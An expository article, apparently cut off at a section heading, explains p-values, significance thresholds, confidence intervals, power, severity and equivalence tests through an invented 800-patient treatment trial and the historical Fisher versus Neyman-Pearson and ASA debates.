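# P-values, significance tests and the case for reporting estimates, in clinical trials and audits of automated decisions

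## P-values, significance tests and confidence intervals

A statistical significance test is a way to judge whether a pattern in data, such as a difference between two groups, is larger than chance variation would readily produce. It usually produces a p-value, a number between 0 and 1. For about a century, researchers in medicine, psychology and many other fields have called a finding "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. A confidence interval uses the same arithmetic but gives a range, such as "1 to 9 percentage points", which shows how large the difference may be and how precisely the data measure it.

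Statisticians have disagreed about p-values and significance tests for almost as long as researchers have used them. Critics object that a yes-or-no verdict hides the size of an effect and the uncertainty around it, which decision-makers need to know. Defenders answer that people who must act need a rule with known error rates, and that without one they will find whatever they hope to find in the data. The dispute matters in clinical trials, where a p-value can influence whether a drug reaches patients. It also matters in audits of automated decision systems, which check whether software that makes or substantially shapes decisions about people, such as whom to interview, treats groups differently.

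### An invented trial

Suppose researchers compare an old and a new treatment for a dangerous illness. They randomly assign 400 patients to each treatment. Within a year, 80 patients die under the old treatment and 60 under the new. The death rates are 20% and 15%, a difference of 5 percentage points in favour of the new treatment.

That difference is an effect size, a measure of how large a difference is. Other effect sizes can be calculated from the same deaths. The new treatment's death rate is 0.75 times the old one's, and there was one fewer death for every 20 patients who received it. All these figures describe the 800 people in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients. They are interested in the true difference, which is the difference that would appear in an unlimited number of patients like these. The observed difference of 5 percentage points is an estimate of it.

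A second trial of the same treatments would enrol other patients and come out somewhat differently. The standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate varies from sample to sample in this way. For a single death rate it depends on the rate and on the number of patients, and here it is 2.0 points in the old arm and 1.8 in the new. For the difference between the arms, one adds the squares and takes the root:

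$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{400} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{400}} \approx 0.027,$$

or about 2.7 percentage points. The formula assumes that one patient's death has no bearing on another's. If patients came from a few hospitals, some much better than others, and each hospital used only one of the treatments, the real standard error would be larger. The formula also takes for granted that the researchers know what happened to everybody. If the sickest patients on one treatment dropped out of sight, the estimate itself would be off, and no standard error would reveal it.

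To calculate a p-value, the test assumes a null hypothesis, which here is that the true difference is zero. Dividing the observed difference of 5 points by its standard error of 2.68 gives z, the number of standard errors between the result and zero, which is about 1.87. If the null hypothesis is true, z in samples of this size very closely follows the bell-shaped normal curve. About 6% of the area under that curve lies more than 1.87 from zero in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.06. This means that if the treatments were equally good, roughly 6 in 100 trials of this size would still show a gap of 5 points or more in one direction or the other.

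*The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) describes a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that a p-value tests all of the model's assumptions at once. In the invented trial, these include random assignment, independent outcomes, complete follow-up and the normal approximation, as well as the null hypothesis. They also include the assumption that the researchers did not choose which result to report by its p-value. If they had examined deaths, strokes and hospital stays and reported whichever gave the smallest p-value, the 0.06 would no longer fit the definition, though the arithmetic would be the same. A small p-value indicates that the data fit poorly with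 the assumptions taken together, but it does not show which assumption is at fault.

Even with the package agreed, the trial can yield p-values other than 0.06. If the researchers count only differences in favour of the new treatment as extreme, they use one tail of the curve and the p-value halves to about 0.03. Fisher's exact test, which treats the total of 140 deaths as fixed, gives about 0.08. From here on, "the p-value" of this trial means the ordinary two-sided figure of 0.06.

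### Verdicts, errors and power

Researchers decide whether to reject the null hypothesis by comparing the p-value with a significance level, a threshold they fix in advance. They reject the hypothesis if the p-value is below the threshold. The significance level is part of the study's design, whereas the p-value is a result, and Greenland and colleagues complain that the name "significance level" invites people to confuse the two. If the level in the invented trial is 0.05, which corresponds to a z of 1.96, the p-value of 0.06 is above it and the result is not statistically significant.

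With 59 deaths under the new treatment instead of 60, the verdict would depend on how the standard error is calculated. The formula above treats the two death rates as different, but the hypothesis under test is that they are the same, and under that hypothesis the better estimate pools both groups. For the trial as it stands, pooling moves z only from 1.87 to 1.86. With 59 deaths, the separate formula gives a p-value just under 0.05 and the pooled formula gives one just over it. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, used this choice of formula as an example of confusion in the practice of their day.

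A rule of this kind can go wrong in two ways. The researchers may reject a null hypothesis that is true (a type I error, or false alarm), or fail to reject one that is false (a type II error, or miss). The significance level controls false alarms. When there is no true difference, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a p-value of 0.98 is as likely as one of 0.08, and 5% of them fall below 0.05. (With counts of deaths, which come in whole numbers, this is only approximately so.)

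The chance of missing a real effect depends on the effect's size. Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a real effect of a given size exists. In this trial, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.3 points, to reach significance. If the true difference is 5 points, the estimates from repeated trials scatter around 5, and slightly fewer than half of them exceed 5.3. The power is therefore about 46%, so a trial like this would more often than not miss a treatment that prevents a quarter of deaths.

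The power of a test depends on the true effect one assumes. With the old treatment's death rate still at 20%, the 400-per-arm trial has a power of about 11% for a true difference of 2 points and about 98% for one of 10 points. The researchers would need about 900 patients per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. With the number of patients fixed, a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. At a level of 0.01, the 400-per-arm trial has a power of only 24% for a 5-point difference.

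### The confidence interval

The researchers can test the hypothesis that the true difference is any given value, not only zero. They measure how many standard errors the observed difference of 5 points lies from that value, then compute a p-value for that hypothesis.

| Supposed true difference (points) | Distance from the estimate (standard errors) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (new treatment worse) | 2.61 | 0.009 |
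| 0 | 1.87 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.12 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 2.61 | 0.009 |

The data fit a true difference of 10 points, which would halve the death rate, exactly as well as they fit no difference. A reader who sees only "p = 0.06" cannot know this.

The 95% confidence interval contains every hypothesized difference with a p-value above 0.05. The quick way to compute it is to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors from the estimate, which here gives about −0.3 to 10.3 points. Zero is just inside the interval because the p-value for a difference of zero is just above 0.05.

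The English statistician Ronald Fisher reasoned in much the same way in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925). Fisher took the heights of 1,164 men, found an average of 68.64 inches, and noted that the sample departed significantly from any population whose average lay outside 68.48 to 68.80. Fisher concluded that the true average was "likely" to lie between those limits. Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician, gave such ranges their modern justification and was much stricter about the wording. Over a long run of valid applications, the method produces 95% intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. Neyman would say only that the single interval from −0.3 to 10.3 came from a method with that record.

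The interval depends on the same model as the p-value. If patients' outcomes were not independent, or if the researchers chose this outcome because it looked best, the true coverage differs from 95% and is usually lower.

### Fisher, and Neyman and Pearson

How the researchers should interpret a p-value of 0.06 depends on what a test is for. The founders of the subject disagreed bitterly about this, with Fisher on one side and Neyman and Egon Pearson on the other.

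Fisher treated the p-value as a measure of evidence from the data in hand, with a lower value giving more reason to doubt the null hypothesis. In 1925 he called 1.96 standard deviations, or nearly 2, a "convenient" limit for judging significance, since chance alone exceeds it once in 20 trials. A researcher who used 2 as the limit would follow up a false lead once in 22 trials. Fisher also warned that small effects would escape notice when data were few, and that changing the standard of significance would not fix this. *On the origins of the .05 level of statistical significance* (Cowles and Davis, 1982) traces the move toward conventional levels to the turn of the twentieth century and credits Fisher with the first formal statement of the 0.05 criterion.

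Fisher applied the threshold less strictly than later researchers did. He told readers of one of the book's tables that a p-value between 0.1 and 0.9 gave no reason to suspect the hypothesis, while one below 0.02 strongly indicated that the hypothesis failed to account for the facts. The invented trial's p-value of 0.06 falls between 0.02 and 0.1, so a follower of Fisher would probably call it suggestive and run another trial.

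Neyman and Pearson started from an old disagreement between two French mathematicians. Joseph Bertrand doubted that calculating probabilities could show whether a particular cluster of stars was a real system or an accident. Émile Borel thought such tests could work if one chose the right feature of the data. Neyman and Pearson agreed with Bertrand about the single case, holding that no test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis was true or false. They proposed looking instead for "rules to govern our behaviour", which would ensure that in the long run "we shall not be too often wrong". On this view, the merit of a test depends on its error rates over many uses.

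This allowed them to ask why one should use this test and not another, which Fisher had left to the experimenter's sense of the problem. They proposed naming the alternatives to the null hypothesis, capping the rate of false alarms, and then choosing the test with the fewest misses. In their view, mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator". As an example, they recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, where the answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine and on how dangerous a freed criminal would be.

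When the rule is applied strictly, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the p-value falls. Lakens's textbook chapter *Using p-values to test a hypothesis* gives the example of a level of 0.01, at which p-values of 0.006 and 0.000001 lead to the same decision. In the invented trial, where the level is 0.05, a p-value of 0.06 leads to the same decision as 0.60, which is not to reject the null hypothesis. Not rejecting it need not mean declaring the treatments equal, since the 1933 paper allowed an investigator whose result missed the threshold to remain "in doubt".

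The pharmacologist Michael Lew (2019) describes evidence as local, because it concerns a particular data set and set of hypotheses, and error rates as global, because they are properties of the procedure. The two can call for different tests, as Lehmann (1993) shows in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses* with an example from the statistician David Cox. A coin toss decides whether a laboratory measures something with a precise instrument or a rough one, and the laboratory knows which one it used. Fisher would compute the p-value for that instrument alone. A test with the greatest power over the whole procedure, including the coin toss, has a false-alarm rate above the nominal level with one instrument and below it with the other, which lets it detect real effects more often overall. That trade-off may suit a factory inspecting thousands of batches, but a scientist with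 one measurement has less reason to accept it.

The dispute grew more bitter with time. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, Fisher (1955) blamed misapprehensions for the attempt to recast significance tests as an "acceptance procedure" that leads to decisions. He also objected, correctly, that nobody can calculate the rate of misses from the null hypothesis alone, which is why every power figure for the invented trial was given for an assumed true difference. Neyman kept the language of behaviour but used it broadly. Lakens points out that Neyman's "acts" included asserting a scientific claim or adopting an attitude towards a hypothesis, so the theory covered more than factory inspection and government policy.

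Pearson stood somewhere between Fisher and Neyman. Replying to Fisher in 1955, he agreed that a test in science is "a means of learning", conceded that some of the old wording was poorly chosen, and left the phrase "inductive behaviour" for Neyman to defend. In *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?*, Mayo (1992) goes further and argues that Pearson rejected the purely behavioural reading, and that the theory grew out of a wish to distinguish genuine effects from spurious ones. If Mayo is right, the usual picture of two separate camps partly reflects the positions of Fisher and Neyman rather than Pearson's.

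### How practice merged them

Most researchers now combine parts of Fisher's theory with parts of Neyman and Pearson's. In a typical trial, they calculate a sample size that gives 80% or 90% power, which comes from Neyman and Pearson. They test a hypothesis of no difference, report an exact p-value and treat a very small one as stronger evidence, which comes from Fisher. They then call the result significant or not depending on whether the p-value is below 0.05, and often treat that label as the finding. Lakens calls psychologists' version of this mixture an "imperfect hybrid".

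Printed tables did much to establish fixed significance levels. Computing exact p-values by hand was laborious, and Fisher's book saved space by listing only the values that a result had to exceed at selected levels such as 5% and 1%. Lehmann quotes a 1978 letter in which Pearson told Neyman that their work would have been much harder without those tables, because the idea of controlling false alarms "would not have come so readily". Neyman and Pearson thus took the fixed level from Fisher into their rival theory. Fisher later attacked their use of it, writing that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" to apply from year to year and in all circumstances. Neyman and Pearson had never recommended a standard level. In Lehmann's judgement, both schools would have given the uniform 0.05 level of modern practice lukewarm support at most.

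Lehmann did not think the hybrid was incoherent in itself. Computers have removed the old reason for using tabulated levels, so a researcher can report the p-value and add a statement about significance at a stated level when somebody needs a definite decision. On this account, a combined theory still lacks a principle for choosing the long run to which the probabilities refer, as in the case of the coin and the two instruments. That gap is real, but it seldom matters in a plain comparison of two arms. A more common problem is that people use the hybrid without knowing which part of it they are relying on. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, reports that misreadings are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

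### The American Statistical Association's dispute

In February 2014 George Cobb, a retired professor of statistics, posted to a discussion forum of the American Statistical Association, the largest professional body in the field. He asked why so many colleges teach p = 0.05, and answered that they teach it because it is used by scientists and journal editors, who use it because they learned it in college. Around the same time, many published findings were failing when other researchers repeated the studies, and the editors of *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* later banned p-values. The association's board asked its executive director, Ronald Wasserstein, to gather experts with differing views. Twenty of them met for two days in October 2015, and the association published a statement in March 2016. It had never before taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice like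 this one.

Wasserstein and Lazar present the statement as six principles, and say plainly that nothing in it is new. In paraphrase:

1. A p-value can show how poorly data fit a specified statistical model.
2. It is neither the probability that a hypothesis is true nor the probability that chance alone produced the data.
3. Scientists, businesses and policymakers should not rest a conclusion only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.
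4. Sound inference depends on complete and open reporting, including how many analyses the researchers ran.
5. Neither a p-value nor statistical significance measures how large or how important an effect is.
6. Taken alone, a p-value is a poor measure of the evidence about a model or hypothesis.

The drafting of the statement was contentious. To keep the text simple, the group left out alternative hypotheses, types of error and power, over the objections of some members. Those are the central ideas of Neyman and Pearson, so the statement is mostly about the p-value as Fisher understood it. In it, the group did not ask anyone to stop using the phrase "statistically significant".

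Three years later the association's journal *The American Statistician* published a special issue of 43 papers on what might come next. In its editorial, *Moving to a World Beyond "p < 0.05"*, Wasserstein, Schirm and Lazar (2019) urged researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant", along with variants such as "nonsignificant" and asterisks in tables. Researchers could still report p-values as continuous quantities, with estimates and intervals beside them, but should not use any threshold to classify results, including by checking whether a confidence interval contains zero. A report of the invented trial would then give the estimated difference of 5 points, the interval from −0.3 to 10.3 and the p-value of 0.06, and discuss what differences of that size would mean for patients, without giving a verdict. The editors offered no single replacement for the significance test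 and doubted that statisticians would ever agree on one.

Because Wasserstein was the association's executive director, readers could easily take the editorial for official policy. Karen Kafadar, the association's president in 2019, convened a task force to address that concern. The association's membership magazine, Amstat News, published its conclusions as *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021). The task force defended p-values and significance tests as well-understood tools that, "when properly applied and interpreted", make conclusions more rigorous. It briefly addressed thresholds, calling them "helpful when actions are required" and saying that anyone who needs one should base it on the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision. It did not endorse 0.05 for every purpose. Its position on thresholds is close to what Neyman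 and Pearson wrote in 1933.

In the ten years to March 2026, the original statement drew more than 8,000 citations and 850,000 views. Wasserstein thought it had made journal editors more careful. Leading medical journals had already begun to prefer confidence intervals to bare p-values, but no major scientific body had adopted the six principles and urged researchers to follow them, and the phrase "statistically significant" remained in common use. The most widely cited recent proposal for reform keeps a threshold but makes it stricter. Daniel Benjamin and many colleagues argued in 2018 that claims of new discoveries should require a p-value below 0.005. They estimated that this would make such claims about twice as likely to replicate. Benjamin was still using that standard in 2026. David Spiegelhalter, a former president of Britain's Royal Statistical Society, said in 2017 that p-values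 were "just too familiar and useful" to eliminate, and nine years later he doubted that the issue was so important.

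## The case for testing against a fixed threshold

The most careful defenders of significance tests have better reasons than familiarity for keeping them. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, the psychologist Daniël Lakens and the epidemiologist John Ioannidis all want to keep thresholds for p-values. Mayo and Lakens insist that researchers fix the threshold before they see the data, and most of the defence depends on that condition.

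### What a threshold limits

If 1,000 teams each test a useless new treatment at the 0.05 level, about 25 of them will find it significantly better than the existing one. This limit on false alarms is the same whether the treatments seemed promising or absurd beforehand, so a drug company and a sceptic can agree on it while disagreeing about the drug. Mayo and Hand (2022) argue in *Statistical significance and its critics* that it also helps in interpreting a single result. When a p-value is 0.01, a treatment that did nothing would have given a less striking result 99 times in 100, which is a reason to think this one does something.

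The 5% limit on false alarms no longer holds when a team runs many tests and reports the best. With 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests. Each of the 20 p-values must then be 0.0025 or lower, and the chance of any false alarm returns to just under 5%. At that level, the invented trial's power to detect a 5-point difference falls from 46% to 12%. A milder remedy by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the rejected hypotheses. Researchers rank the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on. They then reject the hypothesis with the last p-value below its threshold, and all those ranked before it.

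Both remedies work by moving a threshold. Mayo and Hand quote Hurlbert and colleagues, who oppose thresholds, as answering "you can't. And shouldn't try!" to the question of how to control errors across a set of tests without a threshold.

A fixed threshold also restrains people who would prefer to choose the standard later. Scott Harkonen, the chief executive of the drug company InterMune, issued a press release reporting that a drug prolonged survival in a fatal lung disease. The trial had missed its main goal and ten secondary ones. The press release did not mention that the benefit came from a subgroup Harkonen had found by searching the unblinded data. A court found him guilty of wire fraud in 2009, and in a later appeal the defence cited the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement as proof that the government's statistical reasoning was wrong. Mayo and Hand think the statement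 gave the defence some grounds for this argument. But the statement's fourth principle is that researchers should disclose how many analyses they ran, which Harkonen had not done.

Opponents reply that the threshold itself creates the temptation to hunt for small p-values. A researcher with a p-value of 0.09 who needs 0.05 has a strong incentive to try another subgroup, and without the threshold could simply report 0.09. Ioannidis expects that removing the threshold would make matters worse. In a passage that Mayo (2019) quotes at length in *P-Value Thresholds*, he predicts that "any result may be directly claimed to reflect an important signal". Mayo's own argument is slightly different. She argues that researchers would go on hunting for small p-values, because nobody can sensibly present a large one as evidence of an effect, but their critics would no longer have an agreed threshold to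 hold them to.

The evidence on this is indirect. Mayo and Hand cite a finding that medical researchers still often switch outcomes between the plan and the report, despite official trial registers. Setting a standard in advance therefore doesn't stop switching, but it does make it detectable, since reviewers could find the switches only by comparing reports with registered plans. That is probably due more to the registered plan than to the 0.05 threshold.

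Mayo argues that data do not test a claim if researchers cannot name in advance any result that would fail to support it. Similarly, nobody can say that a finding has failed to replicate without some standard for failure. In *Comments on “The ASA p-value statement 10 years on”* (2026), Mayo answers the objection that a p-value is calculated by assuming a result is a fluke, and so cannot count against that assumption. Proofs by contradiction also start from the assumption they refute. To show that there is no smallest positive fraction, one assumes there is one, halves it and gets a smaller one. The analogy is imperfect, because a contradiction is impossible, whereas a p-value of 0.01 is only unusual. Fisher therefore wanted more than one small p-value, and called a phenomenon demonstrable only when researchers could design an experiment that would rarely fail to give a significant result.

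Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, adds that people who give up stated thresholds will still use undisclosed ones, since anyone who treats a p-value as low enough to act on has set a threshold. This argument is hard to deny when somebody must act, but it is weaker for a researcher who is adding one estimate to a body of work and does not yet have to decide anything.

### Severity

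Mayo also finds a bare verdict of "significant" or "not significant" too crude, and has proposed a measure called severity to go with it. In Machete's summary, a claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and the test would, with high probability, have given a worse fit had the claim been false. Severity is that probability. Agreement with the data supports a claim only if the test was severe, just as passing an exam shows little about a student if nobody could fail it.

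Take the claim that the new treatment in the invented trial lowers the death rate by at most 10 percentage points. The estimate of 5 points agrees with it, and an estimate above 5 would have fitted it less well. If the claim is false, the true difference is more than 10, and the hardest such case to detect is a difference only just above 10. The severity is therefore the chance of an estimate above 5 when the true difference is 10:

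$$\Pr\left(Z > \frac{5 - 10}{2.68}\right) = \Pr(Z > -1.87) \approx 0.97,$$

where Z follows the normal curve. For the claim "at most 5 points" the same calculation gives exactly 0.5. The severity of a claim that the difference is more than some value is 1 minus the severity of the matching "at most" claim.

| Value (points) | Severity of "at most this value" | Severity of "more than this value" |
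|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Mayo and Hand regard a severity below 0.5 as poor evidence for a claim and begin to take the claim seriously at about 0.8. By that standard, the trial gives good grounds for concluding that the treatment at most halves the death rate, but not that the benefit is at most 2 points. Anyone who reads "not significant" as "no benefit worth having" is making a claim that the trial hardly tested.

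Each severity figure is an ordinary one-sided p-value, or 1 minus such a p-value. The claim that the true value is at most 10.3, the upper limit of the 95% interval, has a severity of 0.975. Mayo and Hand accept this connection, but they object that reporting an interval of −0.3 to 10.3 does not distinguish between the values inside it, whereas severity shows that "at most 9" is much better supported than "at most 4".

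The statistician Christian Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, observed that severity had not influenced the theory or practice of testing, and objected to choosing the direction of a test after seeing the data. In the top row of the table, for example, the claim that the new treatment is better at all has a severity of 0.97, although the two-sided test at 0.05 did not reject the null hypothesis. A company could advertise the 0.97 and omit the test result. To prevent this, the researchers would have to state before the trial what severity they require, and 0.975 would match the two-sided test. Severity therefore refines what one can say after a test, but it still needs a threshold to limit what researchers or companies can claim.

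Another gap concerns trials that may stop early. Corey Yanofsky, a data scientist, writes in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) that Mayo insists on taking early stopping into account but does not work out how it affects severity. The calculation above depends on which results would have fitted the claim less well. When a trial can end at different times, a 7-point difference halfway through and a 5-point difference at the end have no obvious order, so the severity depends on how one ranks them.

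### Three possible decisions

Rice and Krakauer (2022), in *Three-Decision Methods*, review a reading of the two-sided test that offers three decisions instead of two. Researchers may assert that the true difference is positive, assert that it is negative, or make no claim yet. The statistician John Tukey called this a "sensible formulation". In the invented trial, the researchers make no claim yet.

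Two different treatments almost never have exactly the same death rate, so the usual null hypothesis is nearly always false and we learn little by rejecting it. The three-decision reading avoids this old problem because it doesn't suppose that the difference is exactly zero. The error to avoid is getting the direction wrong, which happens at most 2.5% of the time in a two-sided test at 0.05.

On this reading, the significance level also expresses how bad a wrong claim is compared with no claim. Rice and Krakauer assign a loss of 1 to claiming the wrong direction, 0 to claiming the correct one, and half the significance level to making no claim. At a level of 0.05, making no claim has a loss of 0.025, so a researcher who uses that level is acting as if claiming the wrong direction were 40 times as bad as making no claim. At 0.005, it would be 400 times as bad. Researchers who don't see why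 the level should be 0.05 can at least ask whether 40 is about right for their problem.

On the same scale, testing can be worse than ignoring the data. Suppose the true difference in the invented trial is 2 points. The researchers will assert the wrong direction 0.34% of the time and make no claim 88.4% of the time, for an average loss of 0.0034 + 0.884 × 0.025, or about 0.0255. If they ignored the data and never made a claim, the loss would be 0.025. Rice and Krakauer find that testing does worse whenever the power is below 12%, and the trial's power for a 2-point difference is just under that. At the customary 80% power, the average loss from testing is about a fifth of the loss from never making a claim.

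The direction of an effect is still very little to learn from 800 patients. Rice and Krakauer concede that it is only slightly more informative than "reject", and that the usual complaints about tests as crude summaries apply to it too.

### Showing that a difference is small

Making no claim is the right response to a small, noisy study, but sometimes researchers want to show that two treatments work about equally well. An ordinary significance test cannot show this, though many researchers write as if it could. The University of Oxford said, when announcing a paper on the subject, that about 50% of papers and conference presentations treat a non-significant result as "no effect", citing unnamed sources.

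*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence tests. Researchers first set limits within which a difference would be too small to matter, usually at the smallest important difference in either direction. They then test two null hypotheses, that the true difference is at or above the upper limit and that it is at or below the lower one. If they can reject both, they conclude that the difference lies between the limits. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (2025) traces the idea to the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, and drug regulators have long used it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is a guide for psychologists, with a spreadsheet.

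Suppose the equivalence limits are ±3 percentage points. In the invented trial, the researchers can reject a true difference of −3 or worse, since the estimate of 5 is nearly three standard errors above −3 (p = 0.001). They cannot reject a difference of 3 or more, because the estimate is above 3 (p = 0.77). The trial is therefore inconclusive, showing neither a difference nor equivalence.

A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer with less work. Each of the two tests uses one tail of 5%, so the researchers can reject both hypotheses exactly when the 90% interval lies inside the limits. Here it runs from 0.6 to 9.4 points. It excludes zero, but the test for a difference uses the 95% interval, which includes zero. With 400 patients per arm, the trial was too small to show equivalence within 3 points. Even if both death rates had been about 17.5%, the 90% interval would have extended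 4.4 points either side of zero.

In a hypothetical trial with 4,000 patients per arm and death rates of 17.5% and 17.0%, the standard error is 0.84 points and the 90% interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.9, well inside the limits. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.55. Neither this trial nor the previous one is "significant", but the first is compatible with a halving of the death rate, while the second rules out any difference as large as 3 points. With 100,000 patients per arm and the same rates, the difference would be significant (p = 0.003), but the treatments would still be equivalent.

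Whether two treatments count as equivalent depends on the limits chosen. Someone who wanted to declare the treatments in the first trial equivalent could choose a limit of 10 points, and the interval from 0.6 to 9.4 would fit. Tomek and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state and justify their limits prominently, and suggest questions such as what is the smallest result that would change clinical practice. For generic drugs, the standard rule is that the 90% interval for the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original's must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. There is no such convention for deaths. Researchers who set a limit of 3 points are willing to overlook up to 3 extra deaths among every 100 patients, and they should have to justify that choice.

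The same logic works for claims that a difference is large enough to matter. Mayo and Hand cite a Covid-19 vaccine trial whose null hypothesis was that the vaccine's efficacy did not exceed 30%, so that a significant result would mean more than "better than nothing". Equivalence tests also suit people who dislike thresholds, who can read the two p-values as a matter of degree or compare the interval with the limits without drawing a yes-or-no conclusion. An auditor comparing how often software selects men and women could do either.

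### Where to put the threshold

These repairs leave the level at 0.05. Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, in *Redefine statistical significance* (2018), with Ioannidis among the signatories, would lower it to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and call results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". Their main argument concerns the share of significant findings that are false, which a 5% limit on false alarms does not control. If a fraction φ of the null hypotheses that a field tests are true, that share is

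$$\frac{\alpha\varphi}{\alpha\varphi + (1-\beta)(1-\varphi)},$$

where α (alpha) is the significance level and 1 − β is the power. Benjamin and colleagues think that psychologists may test only one real effect for every ten true null hypotheses. Then out of 1,100 studies with 80% power, 100 examine real effects and find 80 of them, while the other 1,000 produce 50 false alarms. About 38% of the significant findings are false. At a level of 0.005 there are only 5 false alarms, and if the power stays at 80% the share falls to 6%.

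Keeping the power at 80% takes about 70% more participants. For a 5-point difference in death rates, the researchers would need about 1,500 patients per arm instead of 900. If the studies stay the same size, power drops from 80% to 50%, so the field misses 50 of its 100 real effects instead of 20. The invented trial, with 400 patients per arm, would have a power of 17%.

The proposal's supporters also point to replications. In a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, 23 of the 47 original findings with p-values below 0.005 replicated (49%), compared with 11 of the 45 with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05 (24%). *Justify your alpha* (Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues, 2018), whose 88 authors include Mayo, notes that the p-value for this difference is 0.015, which is only suggestive by the proposal's own standard. Lakens and colleagues also think that part of the gap comes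 from researchers who tried one analysis after another until the p-value fell below 0.05. If so, researchers might do the same to get below 0.005, though that would be harder.

Miller and Ulrich (2019), in *The quest for an optimal alpha*, compared significance thresholds by giving each true discovery and each error a value and holding the total number of participants in a field constant. With the values they examined, 0.005 performed best when fewer than about 10% of the effects tested were real, and 0.05 performed best when more than about 40% were. In between, the best threshold depended heavily on the penalty for a false positive. The 0.005 proposal is therefore reasonable for long-shot discoveries but wasteful for well-founded hypotheses, and choosing a threshold depends on the percentage of tested effects that are real, which few fields know even roughly.

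Lakens and colleagues want researchers to justify the significance level for each study before collecting data. Like the editors of *The American Statistician*, they recommend dropping the label "statistically significant", but they disagree with the editors about the threshold. Different levels are already normal in some fields. Particle physicists ask for a p-value of about 0.0000003, and geneticists who scan the whole genome use an even stricter level to allow for the number of tests. A researcher working with animals may have reason to accept more false alarms to use fewer animals.

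One way to justify a threshold, proposed by Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012) in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, is to choose the level that minimizes the average of the two error rates, given an effect that matters. If that effect is 5 points, the best level for the invented trial is about 0.19, which raises its power to 71%. With 4,000 patients per arm, the best level is about 0.002. By this standard, 0.05 is too strict for the small trial and too lax for the large one. The calculation treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, but many doctors would not. Researchers can weight the errors differently if they know how much harm each causes, but Machete doubts that anyone can put a figure on the harm of wrongly approving a drug.

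If researchers can justify their own significance level, they could choose it after seeing the result, which a fixed threshold was meant to prevent. A company whose p-value came out at 0.06 could argue persuasively for a threshold of 0.10. The justification protects readers only if it is recorded before the data arrive, ideally after other researchers have reviewed it, as Lakens and colleagues suggest.

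### Arbitrary levels and broken conditions

Critics often say that 0.05 is arbitrary, and defenders of thresholds mostly agree. *Manipulating the Alpha Level Cannot Cure Significance Testing* (2018) argues that any blanket level, whether 0.05 or 0.005, forces researchers to pretend that the relative importance of false alarms and misses never changes. Mayo, in *Rejecting Statistical Significance Tests* (2020), would set a minimum threshold for each test rather than use the same one out of habit. A cutoff can be useful even if nothing changes sharply at that point, as with the one doctors use for high blood pressure.

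That argument is a good answer to the charge that any threshold is senseless, but it does not justify using 0.05 just because everyone does. Using a conventional level does stop people with a stake in the result from choosing a level to suit it, an advantage that defenders of thresholds could emphasize more. But researchers can still make other choices to suit the result.

The more damaging objection is that the promised error rate holds only if the researchers chose the hypothesis, the outcome, the analysis and the stopping point without regard to the results, or corrected for any choice that depended on them. Mayo and Hand fully accept this. They write that a p-value that ignores how the researchers selected it is "not a genuine p-value". Benjamin and colleagues cite a sample of recent biomedical papers, 96% of which claimed significant results. A paper can contain many tests, so the figure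 does not prove misconduct. Still, it is hard to believe both that so many studies succeed and that researchers report everything they tried.

Mayo's remedy is to audit the whole study, including the parts left out of the published paper, but readers can seldom do that. Registering the plan in advance helps them, though Rubin (2024) argues in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* that it does not make severity easier to judge once researchers may depart from the plan. Departures are sometimes sensible, as when a measuring device breaks. But the relevant error rate then depends on what the researchers would have done if things had gone differently, which no document describes.

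Randomised trials come much closer to meeting the conditions. If a treatment has no effect on anyone, each patient would have survived or died regardless of the arm they were in, so any difference in deaths comes from the random assignment, whose probabilities are known. Trials also tend to have a written plan with one main outcome, and drug regulators hold companies to agreed error rates. In 2019 the *New England Journal of Medicine* kept thresholds but told authors to use them only where the plan set out a method for controlling false alarms. For secondary outcomes without such a method, authors must give estimates and 95% intervals and leave out the p-values. Tomek and colleagues similarly see a use for binary rules in clinical, regulatory and preregistered work, but think that exploratory research may be better off without them.

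## The criticisms of p-values and of the 0.05 threshold

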